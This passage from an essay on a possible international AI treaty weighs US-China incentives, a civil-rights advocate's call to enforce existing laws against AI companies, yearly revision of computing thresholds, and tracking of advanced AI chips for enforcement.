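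The case for including the United States and China rests on their own interests. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, so a cautious United States has a reason to want a commitment from China. Stubb argues that both countries would benefit from guardrails. The Straits Times reported that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety. Talks are a small step, but each country's fear of the other is likely to influence it more than any threat from outsiders.

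Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he calls on the EU and the American government to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. He is right that governments needn't wait for a treaty. But his plan depends on the companies' home governments, so it would not restrain a developer whose government wants it to go faster.

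A finished treaty could soon be out of date, so some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would have members revise the computing threshold every year. Other researchers think it should change every few months. Frequent revision keeps the rule useful, but a state joining the treaty can't know what it will later require. The state would probably want a veto over changes or a right to leave.

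Waiting also makes enforcement harder. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search only for chips that had disappeared before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work could probably identify the owners of many of the rest, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million would remain unaccounted for.
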